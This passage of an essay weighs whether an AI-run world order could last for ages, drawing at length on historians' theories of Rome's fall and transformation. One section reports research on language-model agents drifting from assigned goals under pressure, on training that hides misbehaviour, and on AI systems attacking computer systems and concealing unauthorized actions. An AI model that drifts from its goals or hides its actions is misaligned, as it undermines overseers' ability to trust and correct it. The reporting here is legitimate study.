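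Majority voting among copies of the AI would remove random drift, but it would not help if one argument changed all of them in the same way. A very cautious institution could guard against this by halting philosophy, or even all technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think that a civilisation willing to stagnate like this could fairly easily stay stable on Earth for millions of years. But if it stopped too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable.

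They are most confident about storing information and defending a dominant institution. They are less certain that people can align AI systems and keep them aligned, though they know of no credible objection to complete stability. Leaving aside a possible encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

### Whether current AI systems keep their goals

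The argument assumes that someone solves alignment well enough. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It could manage with roughly human-level AI and, because it would have no competitors, could use slow, expensive safety methods. They think this easier version is probably solvable with enough time and investment. They expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world if people deploy AGI widely before anyone solves alignment, so failure would not bring back the ordinary rise and fall of human governments.

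Researchers have started to test whether AI agents keep the goals people give them. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents long tasks and pressured them to pursue other goals. All the agents drifted from their original goals to some extent, though some drifted much less than others.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions instead. The researchers scored drift from 0, when the model invested all the money as instructed, to 1, when it invested none of it that way. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very close to 0 for 30 rounds.

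The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 rounds and gave its history to newer models. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started from scratch, usually continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, where the instructions changed the goal partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Many of the others identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell what their predecessor had bought.

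This partly supports the idea of a stable AI ruler. Newer models resisted pressure much better than older ones, and AI companies have released stronger models since. The drift also came from the history a model inherited, which a reset would erase. But a government can't discard its whole history every time it makes a decision. An AI successor would inherit laws, contracts and half-finished projects, and the experiment suggests that a flawed inheritance can mislead a model that behaves well when it starts afresh. The experiment also lasted only thirty rounds of simulated trading, which is a very short test for a ruler that has to last a million years.

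Loyalty may also be difficult to test. Menon and colleagues checked how reliably each model obeyed its original instructions when a user directly contradicted them, but the results did not predict well which models would resist drift. Qwen3-235B did better than most on this direct test but drifted easily in others.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic researchers described a similar problem with training. When they trained a model on ethical dilemmas much like those in a test of misbehaviour, it misbehaved less on the test but did no better in separate audits. Such training can make matters worse by hiding a problem without fixing it. The results generalised better when they trained on documents about the company's principles for its models and stories about AI systems behaving admirably.

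In his December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Lindsey's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months.

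This matters because Finnveden and colleagues hope that supervisors will be able to read an AI's goals directly from its internal workings. They expect large numbers of AGI systems to do most of the analysis, so slow progress by human researchers doesn't refute their view, but it does show that the tools for reading goals this way don't exist yet. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, is similarly mixed. It describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses serious worry about future ones.

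### Whether past change will continue

MacAskill argues that civilisation won't necessarily stay in flux just because it always has been, though many people expect it to. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in a single slot.

The roulette wheel is a useful image because it shows that a long period of change can end, but it doesn't show that historical change will. We know that a roulette ball will settle because we know that friction slows it. MacAskill has to identify something that would slow historical change in a similar way, and he points to the end of death, the ability to choose the values of the next generation, and the approach of technological maturity. The objections above apply to each of these, so the image adds little independent support.

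MacAskill also describes "lock-in escape velocity." A government might at first be secure for only ten years, but use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He concludes that a ruler could reach the point of no return before the technology for permanent rule existed.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each stage. Even though its yearly risk roughly halves with each stage, because the stages double in length, it still has only about a 35% chance of surviving the first ten stages, which last 10,230 years in total, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the per-stage chance instead starts at 10% and halves with every stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

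Finnveden et al. and Karnofsky also think that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that hasn't locked in can still do so later, while one that has is very unlikely to change back. A 0.1% yearly chance of entering a permanent locked-in state would add up to about 63% over a thousand years. The argument depends on such states being possible and on the yearly chance not falling towards zero. The chance could fall if a free society passed strong laws against lock-in, for example, although laws that prevented it forever would themselves be a kind of lock-in.

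Hanson doubts that any single power will get far enough ahead to establish lasting control. He argues that only one scenario in MacAskill's book could plausibly produce permanent control, in which an AI very rapidly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of that scenario. But he still considers lasting control possible, and warns that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between nations could freeze the world's values, even if its founders only wanted to give humanity time to reflect. This worry about a government that lasts differs from his argument that world government might rot.

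Goldstein and Salib also focus on how a permanent ruler would arise. They point out that no institution in history has had the uncontested military and economic dominance that Finnveden and colleagues assume. They call lock-in mainly a question about institutions, not technology. Elections, separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why people in liberal democracies would agree to give it to anyone.

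Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values might strike a bargain and build AI systems to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib reply that contracts and legislation already let people make commitments of varying strength, and that it's unclear why anyone would want one that could last for millions of years. This is a good objection to the idea that the world would vote a permanent ruler into office. It is much weaker if a ruler takes power by force, because that ruler could abolish the elections and courts meant to restrain them. Goldstein and Salib themselves warn that a long-lived dictator could entrench bad policies for longer, and give this as a reason to value democracy more in the far future.

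## Whether Rome's fall had one cause

Anyone who uses Rome to predict how an AI ruler would fare needs a view of why Rome fell, and historians have proposed hundreds of explanations. Kempe (2004), in *Untergänge Roms*, a study of how people have explained the fall, reports that the German historian Alexander Demandt reviewed more than 500 opinions from antiquity to the present. Demandt's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire* (1984), the English version of his list of causes, runs alphabetically from "abolition of gods" to "vulgarization". The second edition of his book, in 2014, raised the total to 227.

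Demandt sorts explanations of Rome's fall from the last two centuries into six types: the rise of Christianity, conflict between rich and poor, exhaustion of the resources people lived on, failures of the state, a natural cycle of decadence, and the spread of the Germanic peoples. He prefers the last, and thinks the empire dissolved because it failed to make citizens of the Germans it had let in.

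Many entries on the list contradict each other. Some writers blamed centralisation and others decentralisation. Demandt also lists militarism and pacifism, capitalism and communism, slavery and the emancipation of slaves, despotism and excessive freedom, childlessness and population pressure. Both causes in a pair could have applied at different times. The army may have been too powerful in the third century, when it made and murdered emperors, and too weak in the fifth. But nobody could use the list alone to work out whether a more centralised ruler would last longer.

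Other entries reflect the worries of the people who proposed them. "Bolshevization" can hardly predate the Russian Revolution. "Decline of Nordic character" and "racial degeneration" come from modern race theory, and "female emancipation" presumably comes from people who feared it in their own countries. Kempe adds the example of media historian Bernhard Siegert, who traced the fall to the breakdown of the Roman archives and postal service.

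An explanation of Rome's fall can reflect the concerns of its time and still be right, since a historian living through an epidemic may notice evidence that earlier historians overlooked. But a match between an explanation and its writer's concerns is a reason for some suspicion, as when a writer on AI concludes that Rome fell because it processed information badly.

Thin evidence leaves room for all these theories. Bury complained in *History of the Later Roman Empire* (1923) that no full account survives of any fifth-century battle, though the armies fought constantly. He thought historians knew more about an Egyptian pharaoh's campaigns in Syria nearly 2,000 years earlier than about those of the last great western generals.

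Beat Näf, who reviewed the second edition of Demandt's catalogue in 2015, recalls that an Oxford reviewer thought the first edition was a bizarre exercise in collecting opinions, though most readers were kinder. Lea Niccolai and three other historians give their own short answers in a *History Today* feature, *Why Did Rome Fall?* One of them, Michele Salzman, thinks Demandt's catalogue shows that historians need to measure causes better and agree on what "the fall" means.

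### Decay from within

Edward Gibbon gave the most famous explanation in the eighteenth century. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, he called Rome's decline "the natural and inevitable effect of immoderate greatness". He argued that distant wars gave the legions the habits of mercenaries, and that the legions then destroyed the freedom of the Republic and later turned on the emperors. To protect themselves, the emperors weakened the discipline that made the soldiers dangerous to them and to the enemy. Barbarians (the Roman word for peoples outside the empire) eventually overwhelmed the weakened army.

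In Gibbon's account, Christianity hastened a decline that had other causes, although people often remember him as blaming Christianity for Rome's fall. He said that the clergy discouraged the active virtues, that money for soldiers' pay went to monks and nuns, and that religious quarrels distracted the emperors. But he also thought that the bishops helped hold the empire together and that Christianity made the conquerors less ferocious. He suspected that the Romans who became monks would have found another way to avoid serving their country if they hadn't entered monasteries.

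Gibbon's theory implies that Rome's fall was inevitable but doesn't predict when it would happen. The empire reached its greatest extent in AD 117, and the western half survived for another 359 years. Gibbon wrote that we should be surprised it lasted so long. Kempe classes this as a theory of partial necessity, in which accidents can hasten or delay the fall but can't prevent it. Such a theory is very hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any surviving empire will fall later.

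Gibbon may also have chosen his explanation before he wrote most of the history. Ghosh (2012) notes in *Gibbon Observed* that Gibbon dated the essay to before 1774 in his memoirs, though a newer view is that he wrote it in 1780. The first volume of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* appeared in 1776.

### Pressure from outside

In late summer 376, two groups of Goths arrived at the Danube and asked the emperor Valens for asylum. The Huns, nomads from the steppe, had broken the Goths' control of the lands north of the Black Sea. In *Visigoths and the fall of Rome*, Heather asks whether the Goths' crossing was a cause or an effect of Rome's collapse.

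Peter Heather, a historian at King's College London, thinks it was a cause. His main opponents believe the empire was already failing economically. History News Network's *Why Did Rome Fall?* describes the evidence against that view. Modern ploughs bring buried Roman pottery to the surface. Since the 1970s archaeologists have collected it field by field, using its density to locate settlements and its style to date them. They expected to find the countryside in decline in the fourth century, but across most of the empire they found more farming than ever before.

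The surveys also change the interpretation of the third-century inflation, which older historians took as a symptom of decay. A new Persian dynasty, the Sassanians, had defeated three Roman emperors, and Rome needed a much larger army. It didn't have enough silver to pay the extra soldiers, so it put less silver in each coin. On this reading, the inflation resulted from Rome's response to a foreign threat, which it had contained by the end of the century.

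Heather's account of the fifth century depends on the fact that provincial taxes paid for the army that protected the provinces. Migrants entered the empire in two surges, around 376 and 405, and by about 420 they had combined into two confederations of unprecedented size, the Visigoths in Gaul and the Vandals and Alans in Spain. They defeated imperial armies and occupied or ravaged the land whose taxes would have paid for new ones. Heather estimates that by 425 the West had lost half its central field army and the revenue from a quarter of its provinces. The weaker army then lost more provinces. Roman landowners couldn't take their estates elsewhere, so many made terms with whichever king controlled the district.

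This explains the timing much better than Gibbon does, and every step leaves traces that archaeologists or historians can look for. But high farm output across the empire doesn't prove that the western government was rich. Niccolai argues that Constantinople had been absorbing the empire's wealth since 330, while the West grew poorer and lost people. It's also hard to separate the invasions from Roman civil wars, because each made the other worse. The military historian Adrian Goldsworthy thinks the civil wars wore down the army more than anything else did, and another broke out in 407, just after the Vandals and others had crossed the Rhine.

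### The cost of complexity

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed a more general theory in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by appointing officials, training specialists, building roads and adding layers of administration. All this takes energy and labour, and the first steps usually bring the largest benefits. Later additions achieve less and less, until the society no longer has the resources to respond to a new shock.

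Conquest worked this way for Rome. Suppose a conquered kingdom yields treasure worth 100 units, but the new province costs 5 units a year more to defend and govern than it pays in tax. After 20 years Rome has spent the treasure, but the annual loss continues. Further conquests can cover the loss until no rich neighbours remain within reach. The empire must then pay for everything out of its own harvests, and an invasion or a crop failure can break it.

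Tainter thinks many ordinary people were better off when the state collapsed, because they no longer had to pay for it. Skeletons suggest that nutrition improved in many parts of the former empire, and that medieval men were taller than Roman men. That fits his theory, but also others. If war or disease had killed much of the population, each survivor would have had more land and food, whatever the state had cost.

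Falling returns also don't have to lead to collapse. If each new official achieves less than the last, a government can stop appointing officials. Tainter's argument also requires that new problems keep arriving and that governments can respond to them only by adding complexity. He later discussed an exception, the eastern empire of the seventh century, which lost its richest provinces to the Arabs and survived by making its army and administration simpler and cheaper.

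### Climate and disease

In *The Fate of Rome* (2017), the American historian Kyle Harper attributes Rome's fall mainly to natural causes. As Lambrecht (2023) reports in *Die Frage nach Gefährdung und Verfall des Imperium Romanum*, a review of four recent books on Rome's decline, Harper argues that the empire grew during a warm, wet and stable period that ended around AD 150. The climate was then unsettled for three centuries, and cold from about 450 to 700. Crowded cities and long trade routes also made it very easy for infections to spread.

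Harper puts three pandemics at the turning points. The first, which he thinks was smallpox, arrived in 165 and killed seven or eight million of the empire's roughly 75 million people. The second, which he compares to Ebola, struck during a drought in the middle of the third century. The third, the Justinianic plague, was bubonic. It arrived in 541 and returned repeatedly until 749. Harper also links the climate to the invasions, describing the Huns as armed climate refugees on horseback.

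Lambrecht finds Harper's book gripping but accuses him of determinism, because the book makes decline seem inescapable from the second century onwards. Harper writes that shocks in the 240s and 250s pushed the empire past the limit of its resilience, yet he also says it had great reserves of resilience under Gallienus, who ruled until 268. Lambrecht also objects that Harper fills gaps in the ancient record with modern findings about rodents and germs, hedging with an occasional "possibly" or "perhaps".

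Dates are another problem. The Justinianic plague arrived 65 years after the last western emperor in Italy lost his throne, so it can't have caused the fall of the West. At most, it helps explain why Justinian's successors could not hold the western lands he had reconquered, and why the East lost Syria and Egypt to the Arabs in the seventh century. Anyone who cites Harper on "the fall of Rome" should specify which of these losses they mean.

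### The toll of the Justinianic plague

In 2018 the Byzantine historian John Haldon and colleagues published a three-part response to Harper in the journal *History Compass*. They agreed that climate and disease belong in Roman history, but argued that Harper selected evidence that suited his story, treated climate records that differ from region to region as one trend, and paid too little attention to how people and institutions responded.

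The quarrel soon centred on how many people the plague of 541 had killed. Harper admits that nobody can give an exact death rate, but he offers 50 to 60% of the population as a cautious estimate. He also thinks that about 80% of infected people died. If both figures are right, 63 to 75% of everyone in the empire caught the disease, including people in remote villages. That may be possible, but it's a bold assumption for a disease carried largely by rats and fleas.

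Lee Mordechai and colleagues challenged such estimates in 2019, in a paper subtitled *An inconsequential pandemic?* They reasoned that if half the population had died, many kinds of evidence should show it. Fewer farmers should have meant less cereal pollen in lake sediments, but the team found no drop they could tie to the plague. They also found no clear break in inscriptions, papyri or coins, and no large increase in mass burials. Many writers of the period never mention the plague. Plague DNA from skeletons proves that the disease reached a place, but not how many people it killed there.

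The Cambridge historian Peter Sarris replied in *Past & Present* that he thought it a mistake to judge the plague by how much ancient writers wrote about it. Procopius, the main historian of Justinian's wars, interrupted his military narrative to describe the horror in Constantinople. Sarris also pointed to a burst of emergency laws between 542 and 545. Justinian supported the bankers, and in 544 he banned workers and traders from charging more than they had before the plague. The government also issued lighter gold coins than usual. Geneticists had found the plague bacterium in graves at Edix Hill in eastern England, where no written source mentions the plague.

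The laws Sarris cites are good evidence of a severe shock. Workers can demand higher wages when many other workers have died, and England passed similar laws after the Black Death. But the laws mostly reflect what officials saw in the capital and other cities. The pollen is better evidence about the countryside, where most people lived, though it comes from a limited number of sites, and survivors may have kept farming the best fields. Both sides could be largely right if the plague devastated some cities and killed far fewer people elsewhere. The evidence doesn't justify applying any single percentage to the whole empire, so a forecaster should not treat "half the population died" as a fact.

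### Accidents and interlocking causes

All four theories so far have a leading cause, though no one who proposed them thought it acted alone. Other historians deny that there was a leading cause. In 1955 the British historian A. H. M. Jones described internal and external problems that made each other worse until the empire collapsed. Historians call an account like this multicausal, and an account with one decisive cause monocausal.

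J. B. Bury went further and denied that the fall had any general cause. The Spectator (1923), in a review of his history, approvingly quotes his verdict that the collapse was "the consequence of a series of contingent events". Kempe lists four such events. The Huns arrived in Europe. Valens brought disaster on himself, dying in 378 in a battle against the Goths he had let into the empire. Theodosius I died early, in 395. The empire had no way of settling the succession that could withstand a crisis.

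The fourth item sounds more like a permanent weakness of the Roman constitution than an accident. Bury doesn't mean that these events had no causes. The Huns moved west for reasons that had nothing to do with Rome. Kempe describes this kind of chance as a collision between independent chains of causes.

Montesquieu, the French political philosopher, had already rejected a view like Bury's in 1734. He argued that if the chance result of one battle ruins a state, some general cause must have made the state that vulnerable. Rome's history supports him. In 216 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroyed a huge Roman army at Cannae, but the Republic raised new armies and won the war. The defeat of Valens killed fewer soldiers but did more lasting harm, so something about Rome or its enemies had changed.

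Kempe doubts that adding more causes solves the problem. A historian can explain Rome's weakness by the barbarians' strength, or the reverse, and may have no way to decide between the two. Every cause also has earlier causes, so historians have to stop somewhere, and he thinks the stopping point is always arbitrary. The British historian Arnold Toynbee went back to a war between Athens and Sparta that began four centuries before the first Roman emperor, and concluded that the empire was doomed before it existed. Kempe infers that nobody can explain the fall by listing causes.

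That seems too pessimistic. Historians may never fully explain Rome's fall, but they can still rule out bad explanations. For example, pottery surveys ruled out the theory that farming collapsed across the whole empire.

Bury's view is also less reassuring for an AI ruler than it might seem. If Rome fell through bad luck, its fall wasn't inevitable, but a ruler that bad luck can destroy will probably have enough of it to fall eventually.

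### Why the East survived

The eastern empire is the best available test of these theories. It had the same laws, army, taxes and religion as the West, and it outlasted the last western emperor by almost a thousand years. A historian who blames something both halves shared also needs to explain why it destroyed only the West.

Christianity fails this test as a sufficient cause, since the East was at least as Christian as the West. Bureaucracy, heavy taxes and slavery fail it too. Weak heirs are also a doubtful explanation, because children came to the throne in both halves of the empire. Tainter's theory has the same problem, because the East's government was just as complex in the fifth century, and the simplification he admired came two centuries later. The plague Harper emphasizes struck Constantinople directly, and the eastern state survived for another nine centuries.

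Even invasion cannot by itself explain why the West fell and the East survived, because the East was invaded too. The Goths entered through the eastern emperor's territory and killed him there, and the Huns later ravaged the Balkans. Heather's theory does better than the others because it depends on which half of the empire lost its tax revenue. The Vandals eventually took North Africa, one of the West's richest regions. The East drew much of its revenue from Egypt, Syria and Asia Minor, which invaders from the Danube could not reach. Gibbon had already credited the walls and position of Constantinople, which protected "the wealth of Asia" and controlled the straits. The East was also fortunate to be mostly at peace with Persia in the fifth century.

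The test can identify what made the difference between East and West, but it can't rule out causes they shared. The eastern government had poor communications too, for example, but they might still have been essential to the western collapse when combined with a problem that only the West had. The test also assumes that the East counts as a success, although it lost most of its territory in the seventh century.

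### Triggers, weaknesses and necessary conditions

Historians disagree partly because they use "cause" to mean different things. A trigger is an event that starts a collapse at a particular time. An underlying weakness makes the damage worse once the collapse has started. A necessary condition is anything without which the collapse would not have happened, and either a trigger or a weakness may be one.

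The History News Network article separates the trigger of Rome's fall from the empire's existing weaknesses. The trigger was the Huns, who drove several groups into the empire within a few years. Rome could have dealt with the same groups if they had come one at a time. The weaknesses included slow communications, farms that could not produce much more after 400, and loose control over local landowners. The empire had lived with these weaknesses for centuries.

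The article also identifies a less obvious necessary condition for the Huns to bring down the West, which is that its neighbours had already changed. Over the first four centuries AD, trade and contact with Rome helped make the Germanic societies richer, more unequal and more warlike, and small groups merged into large ones. If the Huns had arrived in the second century, the groups they displaced would have been too small to survive their first fight with a Roman army.

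These distinctions matter to a forecaster because removing each kind of cause has a different effect. Without the Huns, the West might have survived the fifth century but remained vulnerable to another shock. With faster communications, it might have lost less territory to the same invasion. Removing a necessary condition would have prevented this particular collapse, but other causes might have combined to produce a different collapse. Proving that AI would lack one of Rome's problems therefore falls far short of proving that an AI ruler would last.

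### How one cause can support either forecast

When a writer attributes Rome's fall to a single cause, that choice often determines their forecast about AI. If the cause was overstretch, for example, the comparison gives an AI ruler little to worry about. The western emperors ruled through messages and armies that mostly moved about 20 miles a day, as Heather points out, so they had to leave local affairs to local elites. A radio signal can reach the far side of the Earth in under a tenth of a second, so an AI ruler confined to this planet would hardly have this problem.

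The same happens with succession. Gibbon complained that the happiness of a hundred million people depended on one or two men, "perhaps children", whom luxury and power had corrupted. An AI that doesn't age wouldn't need an heir, so it looks safe on this reading.

Tainter's theory suggests the opposite. A world ruler would have no rich neighbours left to conquer, and if it answered every new problem with another layer of monitoring and control, it would need more and more resources to govern. Tangled software, which Hanson worries about, would make this worse. On this reading, an AI ruler would resemble Rome more than any modern state does, and its speed might only make it complicated sooner.

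Blaming Rome's fall on lost competition leads to an equally gloomy forecast for AI rule. Gibbon thought the Europe of his day was safer than Rome because it was divided into twelve kingdoms, three republics and many smaller states. He argued that a good ruler might govern one country while fools governed others, that rivalry sped up the progress of knowledge, and that frequent small wars kept the armies in practice. A singleton would remove these protections. A writer can therefore quote Gibbon on child emperors to argue that an AI ruler would be safe, or a passage a few lines later to argue that it would decay.

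Even Heather's theory can support both forecasts. If outsiders destroyed the western empire, a world ruler would have little to fear, because it would have no outsiders. But Heather argues that these outsiders became dangerous partly through their dealings with Rome. A world ruler might likewise strengthen its future opponents by giving groups inside its territory wealth, technology or AI systems of their own.

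## Whether Rome fell or changed

All of these theories assume that the Roman West fell. Since the 1970s many historians have argued that it changed gradually into the early medieval world, a view known as the transformation thesis. If they are right, a forecaster who asks whether an AI ruler would share Rome's weaknesses may be relying on explanations for a fall that didn't happen.

### The case for gradual change

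The Belgian historian Henri Pirenne anticipated this view in *Mohammed and Charlemagne*, published in 1937, two years after his death. He thought the Germanic kings who took over the western provinces had kept the Mediterranean economy going. For him the real break came in the seventh and eighth centuries, when the Arabs conquered Syria, North Africa and Spain and cut western Europe off from its eastern markets. As evidence he noted that gold coinage and Egyptian papyrus disappeared north of the Alps after the seventh century.

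Few historians now accept Pirenne's chronology. The imports he listed disappeared at different times, if they disappeared at all, and archaeologists have found serious decline in the West by the late fifth century. He may still have been right that the Arab conquests disrupted trade. Johannes Boehm and Thomas Chaney traced the movement of coins around the Mediterranean and found much less trade between north and south after them.

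The modern version of the transformation thesis owes most to the historian Peter Brown, who studies late antiquity, roughly AD 200 to 800, as a period in its own right. ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), a three-part series by the ancient historian Bret Devereaux, mostly sides with Brown's opponents but treats his side fairly. Devereaux finds few signs of a sharp break in language, literature, art or religion. Christianity kept spreading, Roman and local cultures kept merging, and people wrote important books throughout the supposed dark age. He also says that the survival of the eastern empire gives the transformation thesis a "free, massive point" at the start of every debate.

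Roman law survived too. In 506 the Visigothic king Alaric II issued a digest of it for his Roman subjects. The new rulers often wanted to look Roman, as Kingsley (2005) notes in *The end of the world as they knew it*, a review of a book arguing that Rome fell. Theodoric, the Ostrogothic king of Italy, minted gold coins that showed him in a Roman pose with a Latin inscription. The Franks still had circuses for chariot racing at Soissons and Paris in the 570s.

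The Roman upper class kept much of its position, at least in Italy. In 476 the senate negotiated with the eastern emperor Zeno so that Odoacer could rule, and Odoacer declared himself loyal to Zeno. Niccolai thinks people in Constantinople would have laughed at a traveller who arrived that year to announce the end of the Roman Empire. Salzman would date the fall of Rome by the end of its civic institutions. On her account, the barbarian kings preserved the senate, which went on advising them and governing the city. She blames its end on the Roman emperor Justinian, who gave high offices in reconquered Italy to soldiers and easterners. The senate's last recorded meeting was in 603.

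Walter Goffart applied the thesis to the barbarian settlements. He described the fall of the western empire as "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". In his view, the Romans changed their policy to rely on barbarian soldiers, whose leaders then built kingdoms out of Roman institutions without much violence.

All this is good evidence that Roman culture outlived the western emperors. But most of it comes from bishops, senators and kings. Peasants, who made up most of the population, left hardly any writing, so historians have to learn about their lives from what they threw away.

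### Pots, roofs and cattle

Bryan Ward-Perkins, a historian and archaeologist at Oxford, made the best-known case for collapse in *The Fall of Rome* (2005). He thinks living standards in the West fell so far between the fifth and seventh centuries that we can reasonably call the change "the end of a civilization". Under Roman rule, a peasant in northern Italy might have eaten off tableware made near Naples, stored liquids in a large clay jar from North Africa and slept under a tiled roof.

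Ward-Perkins's main evidence is pottery, which archaeologists can date and trace to its place of origin. Potters at La Graufesenque in southern France fired up to 30,000 pots at a time, and their wares reached Scotland and Libya. In *Monte Testaccio* (2005), he describes a hill in Rome, about 50 metres high, made entirely of broken oil jars. The estimated 53 million jars once held some six billion litres of imported oil. He warns that the state supported imports to the capital, so the hill shows what the Roman economy could do at its most extreme, not what an ordinary town consumed.

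Britain lost the most. In *A Return to Prehistory?* (2005), Ward-Perkins reports that potters there stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century and did not take it up again for almost 300 years. People also stopped building in mortared stone or brick. He admits that they might have given up Roman buildings because tastes changed, but nobody uses a potter's wheel to express a cultural identity. He suggests that too few customers remained to keep specialist potters in work, though he finds this hard to believe. According to *Britain after Rome* in the London Review of Books, people at Cadbury in Somerset dug up 200-year-old cremation urns to cook in.

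The rich did much better. The early seventh-century ruler buried at Sutton Hoo in eastern England had silver from the eastern Mediterranean and superb local jewellery. He also had a rather rough pottery bottle, probably a prized import because it was wheel-made, though a Roman peasant could have owned a better one. Ward-Perkins thinks southern Britain's economy was less complex in these centuries than before the Romans came, and did not return to its pre-Roman level until about 700.

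The decline was milder around the Mediterranean. Potters in northern Italy kept using the wheel, but by the seventh century they mostly made one simple type of cooking pot, while their predecessors had also made jugs, plates, bowls and casseroles. North African tableware still reached Italy, but eventually it went only to a few favoured places and to the wealthy. Ward-Perkins also believes the total quantity of pottery fell dramatically, but concedes that this is very difficult to prove.

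Other evidence mostly points the same way, though each kind can mislead:

- **Cattle.** Devereaux, citing Ward-Perkins, gives the average height of a cow as 115.5 cm in the Iron Age, 120 cm under Rome and 112 cm in the early Middle Ages. He infers that farmers who underfed such valuable animals were short of food themselves. Farmers may also have bred or fed cattle differently once they had fewer buyers for beef, so the figures are better evidence of poorer farming than of hunger.
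- **Settlements.** In one survey near Rome the number of sites fell by three quarters. But a wooden house with a thatched roof and few pots leaves much less for surveyors to find than a tiled villa, so the population probably fell by less than the number of sites. Kingsley gives Ward-Perkins's range as a half to a quarter of Roman levels.
- **Coins.** Ward-Perkins looks especially at small copper coins, as Porreca notes in *Resource Depletion III*. People need small change for everyday purchases, whereas a king can mint gold for gifts and prestige.
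- **Shipwrecks.** The number of known wrecks drops after the second century, partly because merchants switched from clay jars to barrels, which decay on the seabed. When Andrew Wilson counted only ships that carried stone, trade stayed at its first-century level until about 400. This one correction moves the start of the decline by some two hundred years.
- **Writing.** Of the laymen who witnessed charters in eighth-century Italy, only 14% could sign their names. Pompeii's walls are covered in graffiti by ordinary people, but nobody has a comparable percentage for Pompeii.

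A defender of gradual change could explain away any one of these kinds of evidence, but it is much harder to explain away all of them, because their biases have little to do with each other. A switch from pottery to barrels, for example, wouldn't explain why cattle got smaller. Many people in the West became a good deal poorer, whatever happened to Latin or the Church.

### What the two sides disagree about

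Part of the dispute arises because the two sides measure different things. Brown's camp mostly studies religion, ideas and elites, while Ward-Perkins studies household goods. Devereaux finds continuity in culture, a mixed picture in institutions and a catastrophe in economic life. The answer also depends on the region. Most of Ward-Perkins's evidence comes from the West, whereas shipping in the eastern Mediterranean recovered in the sixth century and did not drop heavily until after 650. The claim that the Roman economy had collapsed by 550 is therefore roughly true of Britain but false of Syria.

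One of the real disagreements is about violence. In *The Fall of Rome*, an author dialogue, Heather rejects Goffart's theory of peaceful settlement because the empire resisted every group that entered after 376 and fought for about 70 years before it lost. Ward-Perkins compares the theory to a "tea party at the Roman vicarage". Its defenders can cite the deals that Roman landowners made with barbarian kings, but on Heather's account these came only after the emperor had lost the power to protect the landowners, so they don't show that the defeat itself was peaceful.

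The two sides also disagree about how rich Rome had been. Brown takes the poverty of the sixth and seventh centuries as a sign that historians have exaggerated the earlier wealth. He argues that the state moved goods around by taxing and spending, but that "there had never been a commercial unity to be destroyed". If he is right, there was less wealth to lose. Ward-Perkins's peasant with his African jar is evidence against Brown's view, which Devereaux thinks archaeologists have largely refuted. But the historian Walter Scheidel doubts that the archaeological data show the growth that others see in them.

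Even historians who believe Rome declined disagree about when the decline began. Heather puts the high point of the Roman economy in the fourth century. Devereaux sees a peak in the first and second centuries, a drop in the third, a lower plateau in the fourth and a collapse in the fifth. If Devereaux is right, the economy had been well below its peak for two centuries when the western government fell, so economic decline would be a poor guide to when a regime will end.

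The last disagreement is about values, so more excavation won't settle it. Ward-Perkins thinks it "dangerous" to treat every great change as a move from one equally good system to another, because people then forget that things can go terribly wrong. Steve Muhlberger, whose 2007 essay appears in Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire*, thinks the quarrel is over what civilisation is. If it means a leisured minority enjoying Egyptian bread and Syrian oil while other people die young in mines, he thinks there was less of it after 400, and he doesn't much regret the loss.

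### Whether ordinary people were better off

Luke Kemp goes further than Muhlberger. Kilian reports that Kemp, much like Tainter, thinks people ate better and grew taller after the western empire fell. Kemp adds that dark ages were dark mainly for kings, priests and warriors. According to the introduction to Donald's interview with him, *Collapse for the 99%*, he concludes that collapse has historically benefited 99% of people.

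He is probably right about height. Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019), in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, collected bone measurements from more than 10,000 adults born between 500 BC and AD 750. Few skeletons are complete, so they combined the lengths of four arm and leg bones into a single score for each 50-year period. The score was lowest in the late first century AD, when Rome was near the peak of its power. It rose slowly from the second century and much faster from the fifth.

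This result overturned Jongman's own 2007 finding, based on a much smaller dataset, that thigh bones became shorter after Rome fell. Devereaux included a graph of the 2007 data in his article as evidence of malnutrition, then had to add a note that the newer study had reversed the finding.

But the same study is evidence against the claim that people ate better. Animal bones, fish-salting works and the remains of fruit and vegetables suggest that diets were best when people were shortest. Jongman and colleagues think disease is the most likely explanation. Romans lived in crowded cities, often put the toilet in the kitchen, and carried infections between provinces by road and sea. A child who is constantly fighting infections grows less, even on a good diet. If they are right, people grew taller because there were fewer of them and they lived further apart, and Kemp's tax-collecting elites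 had less to do with it.

Quade and Gowland's *Height and Health in Roman and Post-Roman Gaul, a Life Course Approach*, a smaller study of 844 skeletons from 13 cemeteries, gives a similarly mixed result. The later people had longer thigh bones and fewer of the enamel defects that childhood illness leaves on teeth. They also had more cribra orbitalia, a pitting of the eye sockets associated with anaemia, which may reflect a change in diet. However, both Roman cemeteries were in towns and most of the later ones were in the countryside, so some of the difference may be due to location rather than period.

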